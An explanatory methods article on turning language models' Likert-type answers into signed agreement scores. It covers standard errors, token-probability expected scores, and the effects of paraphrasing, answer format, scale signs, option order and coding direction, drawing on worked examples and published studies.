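# Scoring language models' Likert answers as signed numbers and averaging them over paraphrased prompts

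## What a signed agreement score is

A signed agreement score is a number that represents how strongly a language model agrees or disagrees with a statement. A researcher shows the model the statement with a short ordered list of answers, and assigns positive numbers to answers that agree, negative numbers to answers that disagree, and zero to a neutral answer. The model's answer may change between calls with the same prompt, or when a few words of the prompt change, so researchers usually ask many times and report the average. The sign of the average shows whether the answers lean towards agreement or disagreement, and its size shows how far the average is from neutral.

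Researchers use variants of this procedure on many subjects, including political leaning, human rights and AI itself. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, under 300 prompt configurations. The larger models trained to follow instructions scored mostly libertarian-left. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models how strongly they endorse government actions that restrict a right, and averaged the answers over many scenarios. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a single survey question and averaged five runs per model, but the answers were probabilities, not degrees of agreement.

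### One statement, five runs

In an invented example, the statement is "Governments should license the training of the largest AI models", and the prompt offers five response options. The researcher codes "strongly agree" as +2, "agree" as +1, "neutral" as 0, "disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. The researcher then sends the same prompt to the model in five separate calls, or runs, none of which includes the content of another.

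| Run | Answer | Code | Distance from the mean | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strongly agree | +2 | +1.4 | 1.96 |
| 2 | agree | +1 | +0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | agree | +1 | +0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | neutral | 0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | disagree | −1 | −1.6 | 2.56 |

The mean is the sum of the codes divided by the number of runs, which is 3 / 5 = 0.6. This is between "neutral" and "agree", slightly closer to "agree". No single run can produce a 0.6, so the number describes the answers as a group.

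The variance measures how widely the codes scatter around the mean. The squared distances from the mean add up to 5.2, and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a sample variance of 1.3. The divisor is four because the mean comes from these same five codes, so they lie slightly closer to it than to the model's true average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1.14, and is in the same units as the codes.

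The standard error is the standard deviation that the mean would show if the researcher repeated the whole study many times under the same design, with five fresh runs each time. If the runs are independent, it equals √(variance / number of runs), which here is √(1.3 / 5) = 0.51. Runs are independent if, for a fixed prompt, the answer in one does not influence the answer in another. Separate calls meet this condition, but five answers in one conversation would not, because each answer after the first is generated with the earlier ones in the context.

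So the score is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.51, which is weak evidence even about its sign. The mean is only 1.2 standard errors above zero, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for five observations extends from about −0.8 (near "disagree") to +2.0 ("strongly agree"). More runs would reduce the standard error slowly. With the same variance, it would be about 0.25 with 20 runs and about 0.05 with 500.

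### Likert's scales and single questions

The answer format goes back to Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who published "A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes" in 1932. His respondents answered each statement by choosing one of five options, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". He gave each person many statements on the same subject, coded the answers as numbers, and used their sum as the measurement rather than relying much on any single answer.

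Summing helps because a reaction to one statement depends on more than the attitude being measured. Someone who favours strict rules for AI may still object to the word "license", or may think that governments are the wrong body to do the licensing. Another statement on the same subject will have other quirks. Over a long enough list, the effects of these quirks partly cancel out, while the attitude the statements share remains.

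Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of statements, usually eight or more, together with the summed or averaged score. A Likert-type question is a standalone question with the same kind of ordered answers. Everyday usage calls both a "Likert scale", but Syiem and Velloso (2026) distinguish the two in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a review of statistical practice in research on human–computer interaction.

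Likert had each person answer many statements once each, whereas many studies of language models interpret one model's answers to a single statement, typically repeated many times. Averaging over repeated answers doesn't remove the same things as averaging over statements. A thousand runs on the licensing statement will average away nearly all the chance variation in the model's output, which gives the researcher a very precise answer to one Likert-type question. But the word "license" is in all thousand prompts, so any effect it has on the answer stays in the mean.

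Some studies stay closer to the original. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models an established questionnaire on "primal beliefs", meaning basic beliefs about what kind of place the world is. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times under each condition, with one statement per call. Agreeing with some of the statements counts against the belief being measured, so the study reversed the scores for those statements before averaging each scale.

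### Order and distance

Every calculation so far has treated the codes as ordinary numbers, which the answers do not fully justify. The response options are ordinal data, meaning that they have an order but no known distances between them. "Strongly agree" expresses more agreement than "agree", and "agree" more than "neutral", but we cannot tell from the answers whether the two steps are the same size. In interval data, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. For example, temperature in degrees Celsius is interval data because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

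Syiem and Velloso point out that ordinal categories labelled 1 to 5 could just as well be labelled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. But the change can affect how the mean is read. The five runs average below "agree" with evenly spaced codes, while the same answers in the same order average 16.4 with the new labels, slightly above the 16 that now stands for "agree". A researcher who chooses −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 has assumed that the steps are equal. Researchers have argued for nearly a century over whether that assumption is acceptable. The current dispute is about scores summed or averaged over many statements. For single questions, Syiem and Velloso report that most researchers agree the assumption is not acceptable.

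### What the average runs over

A published score is often an average of averages, and the word "averaged" in a methods section may refer to any of three operations.

Averaging over runs means sending the same prompt repeatedly and averaging the answers. It addresses only the randomness in how a model generates text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* uses five runs of this kind per model.

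Each paraphrase of a prompt should ask the same question in different words. It may reword the statement or only the instructions on how to answer. Researchers average the scores over paraphrases because any one phrasing might pull the answer up or down.

Likert averaged over statements. This varies the question itself, and it makes sense only if the statements share a subject and the researcher has decided which way to score each one. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* averages over statements and runs, but always uses the questionnaire's published preamble, so it does not average over different instructions.

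One study does all three. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) asked models whether they were for or against particular "political aspects", the left-leaning or right-leaning positions that make up a policy issue. It coded "in favor" and "rather in favor" as +1, "neutral" as 0, and "rather against" and "against" as −1. The score for an aspect pools 30 samples and the different wordings:

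score = (answers in favour − answers against) / all answers

With this coding, the five runs in the table would score (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4 instead of 0.6. The study then multiplied each aspect's score by its scoring direction and averaged over the aspects of an issue to get a "left score". For example, a hypothetical model with +0.4 on a left-leaning aspect and −0.2 on a right-leaning one gets (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, because disagreeing with a right-leaning position counts as leaning left.

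### What the score is an estimate of

The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated the study under the same design. The quantity the score is supposed to estimate determines what must stay the same across repetitions and what may vary.

The target may be the model's answer to one prompt. Repeating the study then means sending that exact prompt again, and the 0.51 from the five runs is the right standard error. This target is narrow but sometimes the relevant one, for instance when a company's product always uses the same prompt and the company wants to know whether a new model version answers it differently.

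More often the researcher wants the average answer over a set of acceptable wordings, since nobody cares about one phrasing for its own sake. Repeating the study now means drawing new wordings as well. Suppose each of the five runs had used a different paraphrase, drawn at random from a large pool. The arithmetic would not change, and 0.6 and 0.51 would describe the pool. If all five runs used a single paraphrase, the same 0.51 would leave out the differences between paraphrases and would usually be too small. (The section on averaging over paraphrases splits the variance into its components.)

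Those differences can be large. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate, from 1 to 5, how far an average social media user would support a piece of content. It then repeated the experiment with a reworded prompt that also reversed the scale, and converted the new answers back to the original scale. For tweets, the two versions differed by 1.05 points on average, about the distance from "neutral" to "support", and about 29% of the ratings moved by more than one point. For news items, the average difference was 0.81. Because the wording and the direction of the scale changed together, these figures do not isolate the effect of wording. They are also absolute differences, so increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the overall mean. Still, they suggest that a rating from one prompt is a poor estimate of the average over many prompts.

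Researchers have to decide which wordings count as the same question. Including translations, for example, can change the sign of the result. Samway and colleagues had a second model grade GPT-3.5's free-text answers from 1 to 5, and found that its average endorsement of rights-limiting actions was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Neutral is 3 on that scale, so the signed scores are −0.18 and +1.6. A researcher who treats the two languages as wordings of the same question would report their average, about +0.7, while one who treats them as separate questions would report slight rejection in Spanish and clear endorsement in Hindi.

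The most ambitious target is a model's position on a broader dimension, such as left versus right or support for regulating AI. A signed score is not enough to establish this, because its sign refers to the statement as written. The same problem arises in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers texts that six models wrote about 107 political issues before the Swedish election. The texts by xAI's model Grok predominantly favoured the proposition on 50 of those issues, but that count does not place Grok on the left or the right, since the propositions point in different political directions.

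Assigning scoring directions solves that problem, but the score still depends on the choice of statements. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, with the votes they gave on actual Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further to the right (the mean correlation was −0.77). On the referenda, they were closest to two centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a position on the left–right axis. Both sets of questions are reasonable samples of Swiss politics, and someone who used only one would not have known that the other gave a different result.

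To estimate the model's support for AI regulation in general, repeating the study has to include drawing new statements, and the standard error has to reflect how much scores vary between statements. Five runs on the licensing statement give no information about that variation. They would still yield a standard error of 0.51, and 500 runs might reduce it to 0.05, but the estimate would be based on only one statement.

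## Asking the question and recording the answer

The five answers about licensing came from the simplest method, in which the model picks one response option per run and the researcher records it. A researcher can also read the probability the model gives to each option, or let the model write freely and then classify the text. The same model can get a different score from each method, sometimes with a different sign.

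Sampling one option per run works with any model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) averaged 30 runs per question for all of its models because only 7 of the 25 returned token probabilities. Sampling also suits models that reason in writing before they answer, since the probabilities at the final answer depend on the preceding reasoning. The drawback is random variation, although repeated answers often agree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations. The median share of trials in which a model gave its most common answer ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

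### Expected scores from token probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If each response option has its own token, such as a digit from 1 to 5, the researcher can read the probabilities of those tokens at the point where the answer should begin. The expected score is the sum of each option's probability (p) times its code (c):

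expected score = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + p₄c₄ + p₅c₅

The five probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the model could also begin its reply with another word. Researchers usually divide each probability by the total. In this invented example for the licensing statement, the total is 0.80.

| Response option | Probability | Divided by 0.80 | Code | Probability × code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly agree | 0.08 | 0.10 | +2 | +0.20 |
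| agree | 0.28 | 0.35 | +1 | +0.35 |
| neutral | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| disagree | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| strongly disagree | 0.16 | 0.20 | −2 | −0.40 |

The expected score is −0.10, but a researcher who scores only the most probable option, "agree", records +1. The model is as likely to disagree as to agree (45% each), and its disagreement is stronger.

The average of the sampled answers would approach −0.10 as the number of runs grew, as long as the sampling settings left these probabilities unchanged. The codes have a standard deviation of 1.34 under this distribution, so the standard error would be 0.42 with ten runs and 0.24 with 30. Reading the probabilities removes nearly all of this noise with one call, though some services return slightly different probabilities for identical prompts. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports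 five replies to the same query, which asked for a research quality score from 1 to 4. In one reply, 90% of the probability was on 3 and 10% on 4, so the expected score was 3.1. The five expected scores ranged from 3.08 to 3.18.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether expected scores are also more accurate. They had open models rate political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was, and compared the ratings with human judgements. The models' direct answers clustered on a few numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Expected scores matched the human judgements better. Using expected scores smoothed the ratings less for the larger Llama model than for the smaller one, because the larger model put more of its probability on a single number.

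The researcher has to read the probabilities at the point where the model gives its option. If a model begins with "My answer is", its first token doesn't indicate which option it will choose. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) mentions a possible remedy, which is to supply a fixed opening and read the probabilities after it. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, did this with "Answer:" when 11 open models rated symptoms from interviews. Lin also added up the probabilities of each option with and without a leading space, because the two versions are different tokens.

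When two answer options start with the same token, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of each option's successive tokens. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" start with the same word, for example, and −1 and −2 may start with the same minus sign.

The response options' total probability before the division is worth keeping, because dividing by a tiny total would make a model that almost always refuses look as if it had an ordinary opinion. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) points out that a refusal can be far more probable than any of the options. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), Schwager, Hau and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and found that most put 10–15% of their probability outside the response options, while two put more than 30% there.

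### Numbers and paragraphs in the human rights study

Free text is closer to how people normally use a model, but someone has to turn it into a response option. Samway and colleagues used the same scenarios with free text and with a Likert format, in which the model answered with a number from 1 ("strongly reject") to 5 ("strongly endorse"). They used the model's probabilities for the five digits where available, and otherwise estimated them from ten samples.

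In the open format, the model wrote five one-paragraph answers per scenario explaining whether the action was acceptable, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, put each into one of the same five categories. Two people also classified 100 of the answers. One chose the same category as GPT-4.1 for 80% of them and the other for 62%, and both were within one category of it at least 97% of the time. The two people chose the same category as each other for only 56%, so a single classification can easily be a point off, and much of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

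For 20 scenarios in English, the study also collected ratings from four people and reported how far each model was from their average of 2.86. Adding that gap to 2.86 and subtracting 3, the neutral value, gives these signed scores:

| Model | Likert format | Open format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4o | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.00 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
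| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.10 | +0.71 | +0.61 |
| Average of all 11 models | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored as neutral when it gave a number and as clearly opposed when it wrote a paragraph, while Llama 4 Maverick's score shifted almost as far in the other direction. The average over the 11 models barely changed because such shifts cancelled out, so no single correction could convert scores from one format to the other.

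The study found no significant difference between any model and the four people in the Likert format, but it found significant differences for nine of the 11 models in the open format. Mistral Medium 3 was further from the people in the Likert format (0.39, not significant) than in the open one (0.28, significant), so the lack of significance does not show that the Likert answers were closer to human judgement.

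The answer format can also change how models rank. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models questions from a test of gender bias. Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, where the models more often declined to name either the man or the woman. The Likert version asked how far the model agreed with a statement about one of them, so it changed the task as well as the format. Free text is more direct evidence for a claim about what users will read.

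### Words, letters and numbers

A prompt can offer the response options as words alone, or give each one a key, a letter or number for the model to answer with. The researcher later assigns each option a numerical code, which is separate from any key and need not be shown to the model. For example, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models rate political figures in words, from "very negative" to "very positive", and then coded the words from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Someone who wants scores from −2 to +2 can ask for answers in words and store "agree" as +1. Changing the codes later only requires redoing the arithmetic, whereas changing the numbers in the prompt may change the model's answers.

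The choice of keys can matter. Schwager's team presented the same options with the keys 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5. In most of the models they tested, changing the keys or the instruction wording shifted the answers more than rewording the questionnaire's statements did. Lin compared digits with letters by checking how well each ranked people who screened positive on a depression questionnaire above those who didn't. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.78 with digits and 0.71 with letters.

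Prompts can ask for a phrase instead of a key. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) required models to reply with an exact phrase such as "Somewhat like me". But models also favour some phrases over others that mean much the same. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that they consistently chose "somewhat important" over "moderately important".

### Signed and unsigned numbers

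Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested what happens when only the rating scale in the prompt changes. Their 16 scales combined three choices:

- signed numbers centred on 0, or unsigned numbers
- 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- whole numbers only, or any value in the range

For example, the signed five-point scale ran from −2 to +2 and the unsigned one from 1 to 5. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Because the models rated texts instead of stating their own views, the results are only indirect evidence about agreement scores.

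The study rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest value on the scale and dividing by the scale's length. It then compared the ratings a model gave the same text on two scales that differed in a single choice. It also split the 0-to-1 range into equal thirds, such as left, centre and right, and counted how many texts changed category.

| What changed | Average shift (0–1 range) | Texts that changed category |
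|---|---|---|
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Whole numbers or any value | 0.098 | 19.2% |

A shift of 0.10 on the range from 0 to 1 equals 0.4 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Part of that shift may not come from the scale's influence on the model's judgement. Ordinary variation between runs adds to these differences because they are absolute. Rounding also adds to them, because a five-point whole-number scale has a position at 0.25 and a three-point one does not. But rounding cannot explain the effect of sign, since −2 to +2 and 1 to 5 have the same five positions once rescaled.

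The sign mattered most for toxicity. On scales that allowed any value, the models put 47–52% of comments in the most toxic third of the scale when the numbers were signed, but only 12–22% when they were unsigned. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic". As a hypothetical example, a mildly toxic comment might then get +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the top third.

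Changing one feature of the scale moved 29–40% of texts to another category for toxicity, 13–15% for political leaning and 8–10% for sentiment. Political leaning and sentiment each run between two opposites, while toxicity has no opposite for the negative numbers to represent. Agreement also has an opposite, so it may behave more like political leaning and sentiment. But toxicity was the only one-sided quality in the study, so something else about it may explain the difference.

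A detailed scoring guide made almost no difference to the share of texts that changed category when the sign changed. When three of the models reasoned for longer, that share fell by only 2.6 percentage points.

Experiments with people found similar effects, as Jo and colleagues recount. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, gave respondents scales with the same verbal endpoints, numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. Fewer people chose the lower half when the scale included negative numbers. These numbers led respondents to read the low end as the presence of an opposite quality rather than just the absence of the quality in question. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, labelled a seven-point scale −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7, and the answers shifted towards the positive end.

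Signed numbers in a prompt make the neutral point explicit, but they might also push answers towards agreement for reasons unrelated to the statement. Using words or letters in the prompt and assigning signed codes afterwards avoids this risk.

### Rewording and reordering the answers

In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) paired 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options, and used four formats for the keys. They tested eight open models, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to follow requests.

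The base versions favoured options near the top of the list, gave different answers depending on the keys, and sometimes reversed their answer to the same question. Instruction tuning reduced the variance by about half. When the options were in random order, the instruction-tuned models were more consistent without keys than with them. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model that always answered "neutral" would be perfectly consistent.

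The effect of reversing a scale varies widely between studies. Lin reversed the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". This changed the share of people who screened positive for depression by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the order of the answer choices moved the main measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. The direction of the effect also varies between models, so each model needs its own test. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), inverting the options of a depression questionnaire lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama but slightly raised Qwen's.

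### Four versions of the same scale

A model may favour an option because of its position in the list or its key. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) separated these two effects by shuffling either the answer texts or their keys while keeping the other in place. For an ordered scale, reversing the order of the response options, the keys, both or neither gives four versions of the prompt. The table shows the first and last lines of each version, with invented scores.

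| Version | First line | Last line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = strongly agree | E = strongly disagree | +0.9 |
| 2 | A = strongly disagree | E = strongly agree | −0.1 |
| 3 | E = strongly agree | A = strongly disagree | +0.5 |
| 4 | E = strongly disagree | A = strongly agree | +0.3 |

The example assumes that the score would be +0.4 if list order and answer keys had no effect. The score moves 0.3 towards whichever end of the scale is listed first, and 0.2 towards whichever end has the key A. In version 1 both effects favour agreement, so the score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = +0.9. In version 2 both favour disagreement, so the score is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, and a researcher who used only this version would report the wrong sign. The average of all four versions is +0.4, because each end of the scale is listed first twice and has the key A twice, so the effects cancel.

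Versions 1 and 2 alone also average 0.4, so reversing the words while the keys stay in place is enough to cancel both influences. Other pairs cancel only one. Versions 1 and 4 average 0.6 because A means "strongly agree" in both, and versions 1 and 3 average 0.7 because "strongly agree" is at the top in both.

Using all four versions lets the researcher measure each influence separately. The versions with agreement at the top average 0.7, and those with disagreement at the top average 0.1. Half the difference, 0.3, is the effect of position. For the key, the corresponding averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so its effect is 0.2.

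Before averaging, the researcher has to translate every key back into its meaning, so that E counts as −2 in version 1 and +2 in version 2. On a reversed scale from 1 to 6, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) did this by replacing an answer d with 7 − d. If the researcher forgets this step, a model that always answers "agree" will score +1 in two versions and −1 in the other two, and average 0. Keeping the results for each version separate makes the mistake easy to spot, because the scores have opposite signs.

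A model that ignores the content and always answers A produces a similar pattern even with correct translation. Its scores of +2, −2, −2 and +2 average 0, the same as a neutral model's. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found this problem in two-option moral dilemmas. Across nine models, those that more often gave the same letter in both orders looked more moderate, with a correlation of −0.99 between the two measures. The study therefore reports the share of same-letter answers next to each score.

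In all four versions, "Neutral" is in the middle with the key C, so a preference for the middle position or for C does not cancel out. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) balances position more thoroughly by putting every score in every position equally often, but this requires showing the model some scales out of order. No arrangement of the options removes a tendency to agree regardless of the statement, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears.

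## Choosing the numbers and their direction

After recording the answers, the researcher has to assign a number to each response option and decide which side of the subject counts as positive. The table lists some common codings, each ordered from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement.

| Response options | Codes | Steps between neighbouring codes |
|---|---|---|
| Five | −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
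| Five | −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5, +1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Five, merged into three | −1, −1, 0, +1, +1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Four | −2, −1, +1, +2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Four | −3, −1, +1, +3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Six | −3, −2, −1, +1, +2, +3 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |

With three values, the average code equals the net agreement, which is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) scored models this way on 89 political statements. Using three values requires no assumption about how much stronger "strongly agree" is than "agree", but it discards the strength of the answers. For example, the model whose token probabilities gave an expected score of −0.10 has a net agreement of 0, because it was as likely to agree as to disagree. Its expected score was negative only because its disagreement was stronger.

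Ignoring how strongly respondents agree or disagree can help when some choose extreme options more readily than others. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tested AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that people chose an extreme option in 27% of their answers and GPT-5.4 mini in 2.4%. With codes from −2 to +2, a model that seldom chooses extreme options rarely scores beyond ±1, even if its answers all fall on the same side.

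### Four options without a midpoint

If the prompt offers no neutral option, the codes −3, −1, +1 and +3 make all three steps between adjacent answers equal. With −2, −1, +1 and +2, the step from "disagree" to "agree" is 2, twice as large as the others.

In an invented example, model A always answers "agree", while model B answers "strongly agree" half the time and "disagree" the other half.

| Codes | Model A | Model B |
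|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, +1, +2 | +1 | (2 − 1) / 2 = +0.5 |
| −3, −1, +1, +3 | +1 | (3 − 1) / 2 = +1 |

The models tie when the steps are equal, and A leads when the middle step is wider. (Other spacings can even reverse the sign of a mean, which a later section covers.) A simple formula links the two codings:

score with −2, −1, +1, +2 = ½ × (score with −3, −1, +1, +3) + ½ × net agreement

The wider middle step therefore adds to the score for being on one side, regardless of strength. Model A, with a net agreement of 1, gets the full half point, while B, with a net agreement of 0, gets nothing.

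One argument for the wider step between "disagree" and "agree" is that "agree" keeps the code it has on a five-option scale, with a gap where "neutral" would be. But without a neutral option, lukewarm answers must go into "agree" or "disagree", which probably brings those two options closer together. Equal steps seem the better default unless the study must also compare four-option with five-option answers.

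*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) used ±5 and ±10, which have the same wide step between "disagree" and "agree". A classifier sorted each written response into one of four categories, and the study multiplied the category's code by the classifier's confidence. A response classified as "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.86 scored −8.6. This mixes the strength of the opinion with the classifier's confidence, so "strongly agree" with a confidence of 0.5 scores +5, the same as "agree" with a confidence of 1. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) also weighted codes of ±5 and ±10 by confidence.

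The same problem arises with six options. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) coded the answers from −3 to +3 without a zero and presented each of 12 political statements 100 times. GPT-4o averaged −1.53 on the six statements expressing Republican values. When prompted to answer as a Republican, it averaged +0.90, a rise of 2.43. Because the scale skips zero, each answer that moved from disagreement to agreement added one more point to the total than it would have with equal steps of 1.

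### What signed codes add

Numbering five options from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2 barely changes the analysis, as long as the researcher assigns the codes after the model has answered. Let u be the unsigned code and s = u − 3 the signed code. A bar marks an average, and A and B are two models.

- Mean: s̄ = ū − 3
- Difference between models: s̄(A) − s̄(B) = (ū(A) − 3) − (ū(B) − 3) = ū(A) − ū(B)
- Distance from the mean: s − s̄ = (u − 3) − (ū − 3) = u − ū

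The variance depends only on the distances from the mean, so it stays the same, as do the standard deviation and the standard error. The usual test statistic for comparing two models is their difference divided by its standard error, and it stays the same because neither part changes.

A test of whether one model is neutral also gives the same result if it compares the unsigned mean with 3. Statistical software often compares a mean with 0 by default. For the five runs on the licensing statement, the correct statistic is (3.6 − 3) / 0.51 = 1.2. Comparing 3.6 with 0 gives 7.1, which looks like strong evidence of agreement but only shows that the codes are positive.

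Using signed codes adds the assumption that zero stands for neither side. Some calculations depend on this assumption, such as multiplying a score by −1 to reverse its direction or using its absolute value as the strength of an opinion. Percentage comparisons are unreliable with either coding. A model at +1 scores 100% higher than one at +0.5, but on the unsigned scale the same models are at 4 and 3.5, so the first scores only 14% higher.

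Treating zero as neutral is easy to defend for one statement with an option labelled "neutral", but harder for a whole questionnaire. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) tested whether 24 models differed from a "politically neutral" 0 on several political tests. On the economic axis of the Political Compass they averaged −3.69, with a test statistic of −10.4, which is strong evidence that their average is below zero on that axis. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that there is no reason to treat that zero as the average view of the public, which varies between societies.

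### Changing the unit

Multiplying every code by a positive number b and then adding a constant changes the mean in the same way, and multiplies the standard deviation by b and the variance by b². The table shows the same five answers about licensing under different codings.

| Codes | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Standard error | Distance from neutral in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
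| 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| −2 to +2 | +0.6 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| −1 to +1, half steps | +0.3 | 0.57 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| 0 to 100, steps of 25 | 65 | 28.5 | 812.5 | 12.7 | 1.18 |
| −1, 0, +1 only | +0.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A variance of 0.325 on one scale and 1.30 on another can therefore describe equally consistent answers. Only the three-value coding changes the last column, because it merges options instead of changing the unit.

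To compare scores from different studies, a researcher can convert them all to a range from −1 to +1:

normalised score = (score − midpoint of the scale) / half the length of the scale

Dividing an average by the largest possible score gives a signed version of the 0-to-1 conversion that Jo and colleagues used. Dong and colleagues' average of +2.43 for GPT-4o on Democratic statements becomes 2.43 / 3 = +0.81, and the Political Compass average of −3.69 becomes −0.37, because that scale runs from −10 to +10. The endpoints should be the lowest and highest possible scores rather than the observed ones, because otherwise adding one extreme model changes the other models' scores.

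Normalising doesn't remove differences in spacing. In an experiment with human participants, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a slider with six positions, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and no midpoint. The mildest agreement on that slider, 60, becomes +0.20, while the mildest of the three degrees of agreement in Dong's coding, +1, becomes +0.33.

Normalising scores doesn't make them mean the same thing. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5. The average for the Obama administration was +2.65, or +0.53 after normalising. The prompt tied the size of a score to rough numbers of lives, shares of national income and changes to institutions, so +0.53 is an estimated benefit to the country, not a degree of agreement.

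Another method divides the average's distance from neutral by the standard deviation to give Cohen's d. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* reports averages across 24 models of −3.69 on the Political Compass (d = −2.13) and −11.43 on the Political Coordinates Test (d = −1.07). The second average is farther from neutral, but its d is smaller because the models' scores varied more on that test. If d were calculated from repeated runs of one model, it would become very large for any model that almost always gives the same answer.

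### Which way a statement counts

In the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs), agreement can count for or against the dimension being measured. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, built the survey from 20 topics with 12 to 38 questions each. "Polar" topics set two positions against each other, such as "AI Precautionary vs. Optimism", while the others cover personal preferences, such as the importance of job security in a career. The researchers asked ten models each question five times and had them answer directly, after reasoning, or after reconsidering a first answer.

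On polar topics, negative codes stand for the position named first and positive codes for the one named second. One question asks whether there should be more government regulation of AI development:

| Response option | Code |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | −1.0 |
| Agree | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.0 |
| Disagree | +0.5 |
| Strongly disagree | +1.0 |
| Refused | none |

"Strongly agree" scores −1.0 because positive scores on this topic mean optimism about AI, and the survey counts support for regulation as precaution. Scored this way, the five answers about licensing would average −0.3 instead of +0.6. The answers are the same, but −0.3 measures optimism about AI, while +0.6 measures agreement with one statement.

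Reversing a signed score only means changing its sign, while reversing an unsigned score u on a scale from 1 to 5 means replacing it with 6 − u.

Which end of the scale counts as positive is arbitrary, and studies differ. *Only a Little to the Left* gives left-leaning answers negative scores, while *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) uses +1 for exclusively pro-Democratic answers. Anyone combining published scores in a table has to make them run in the same direction first.

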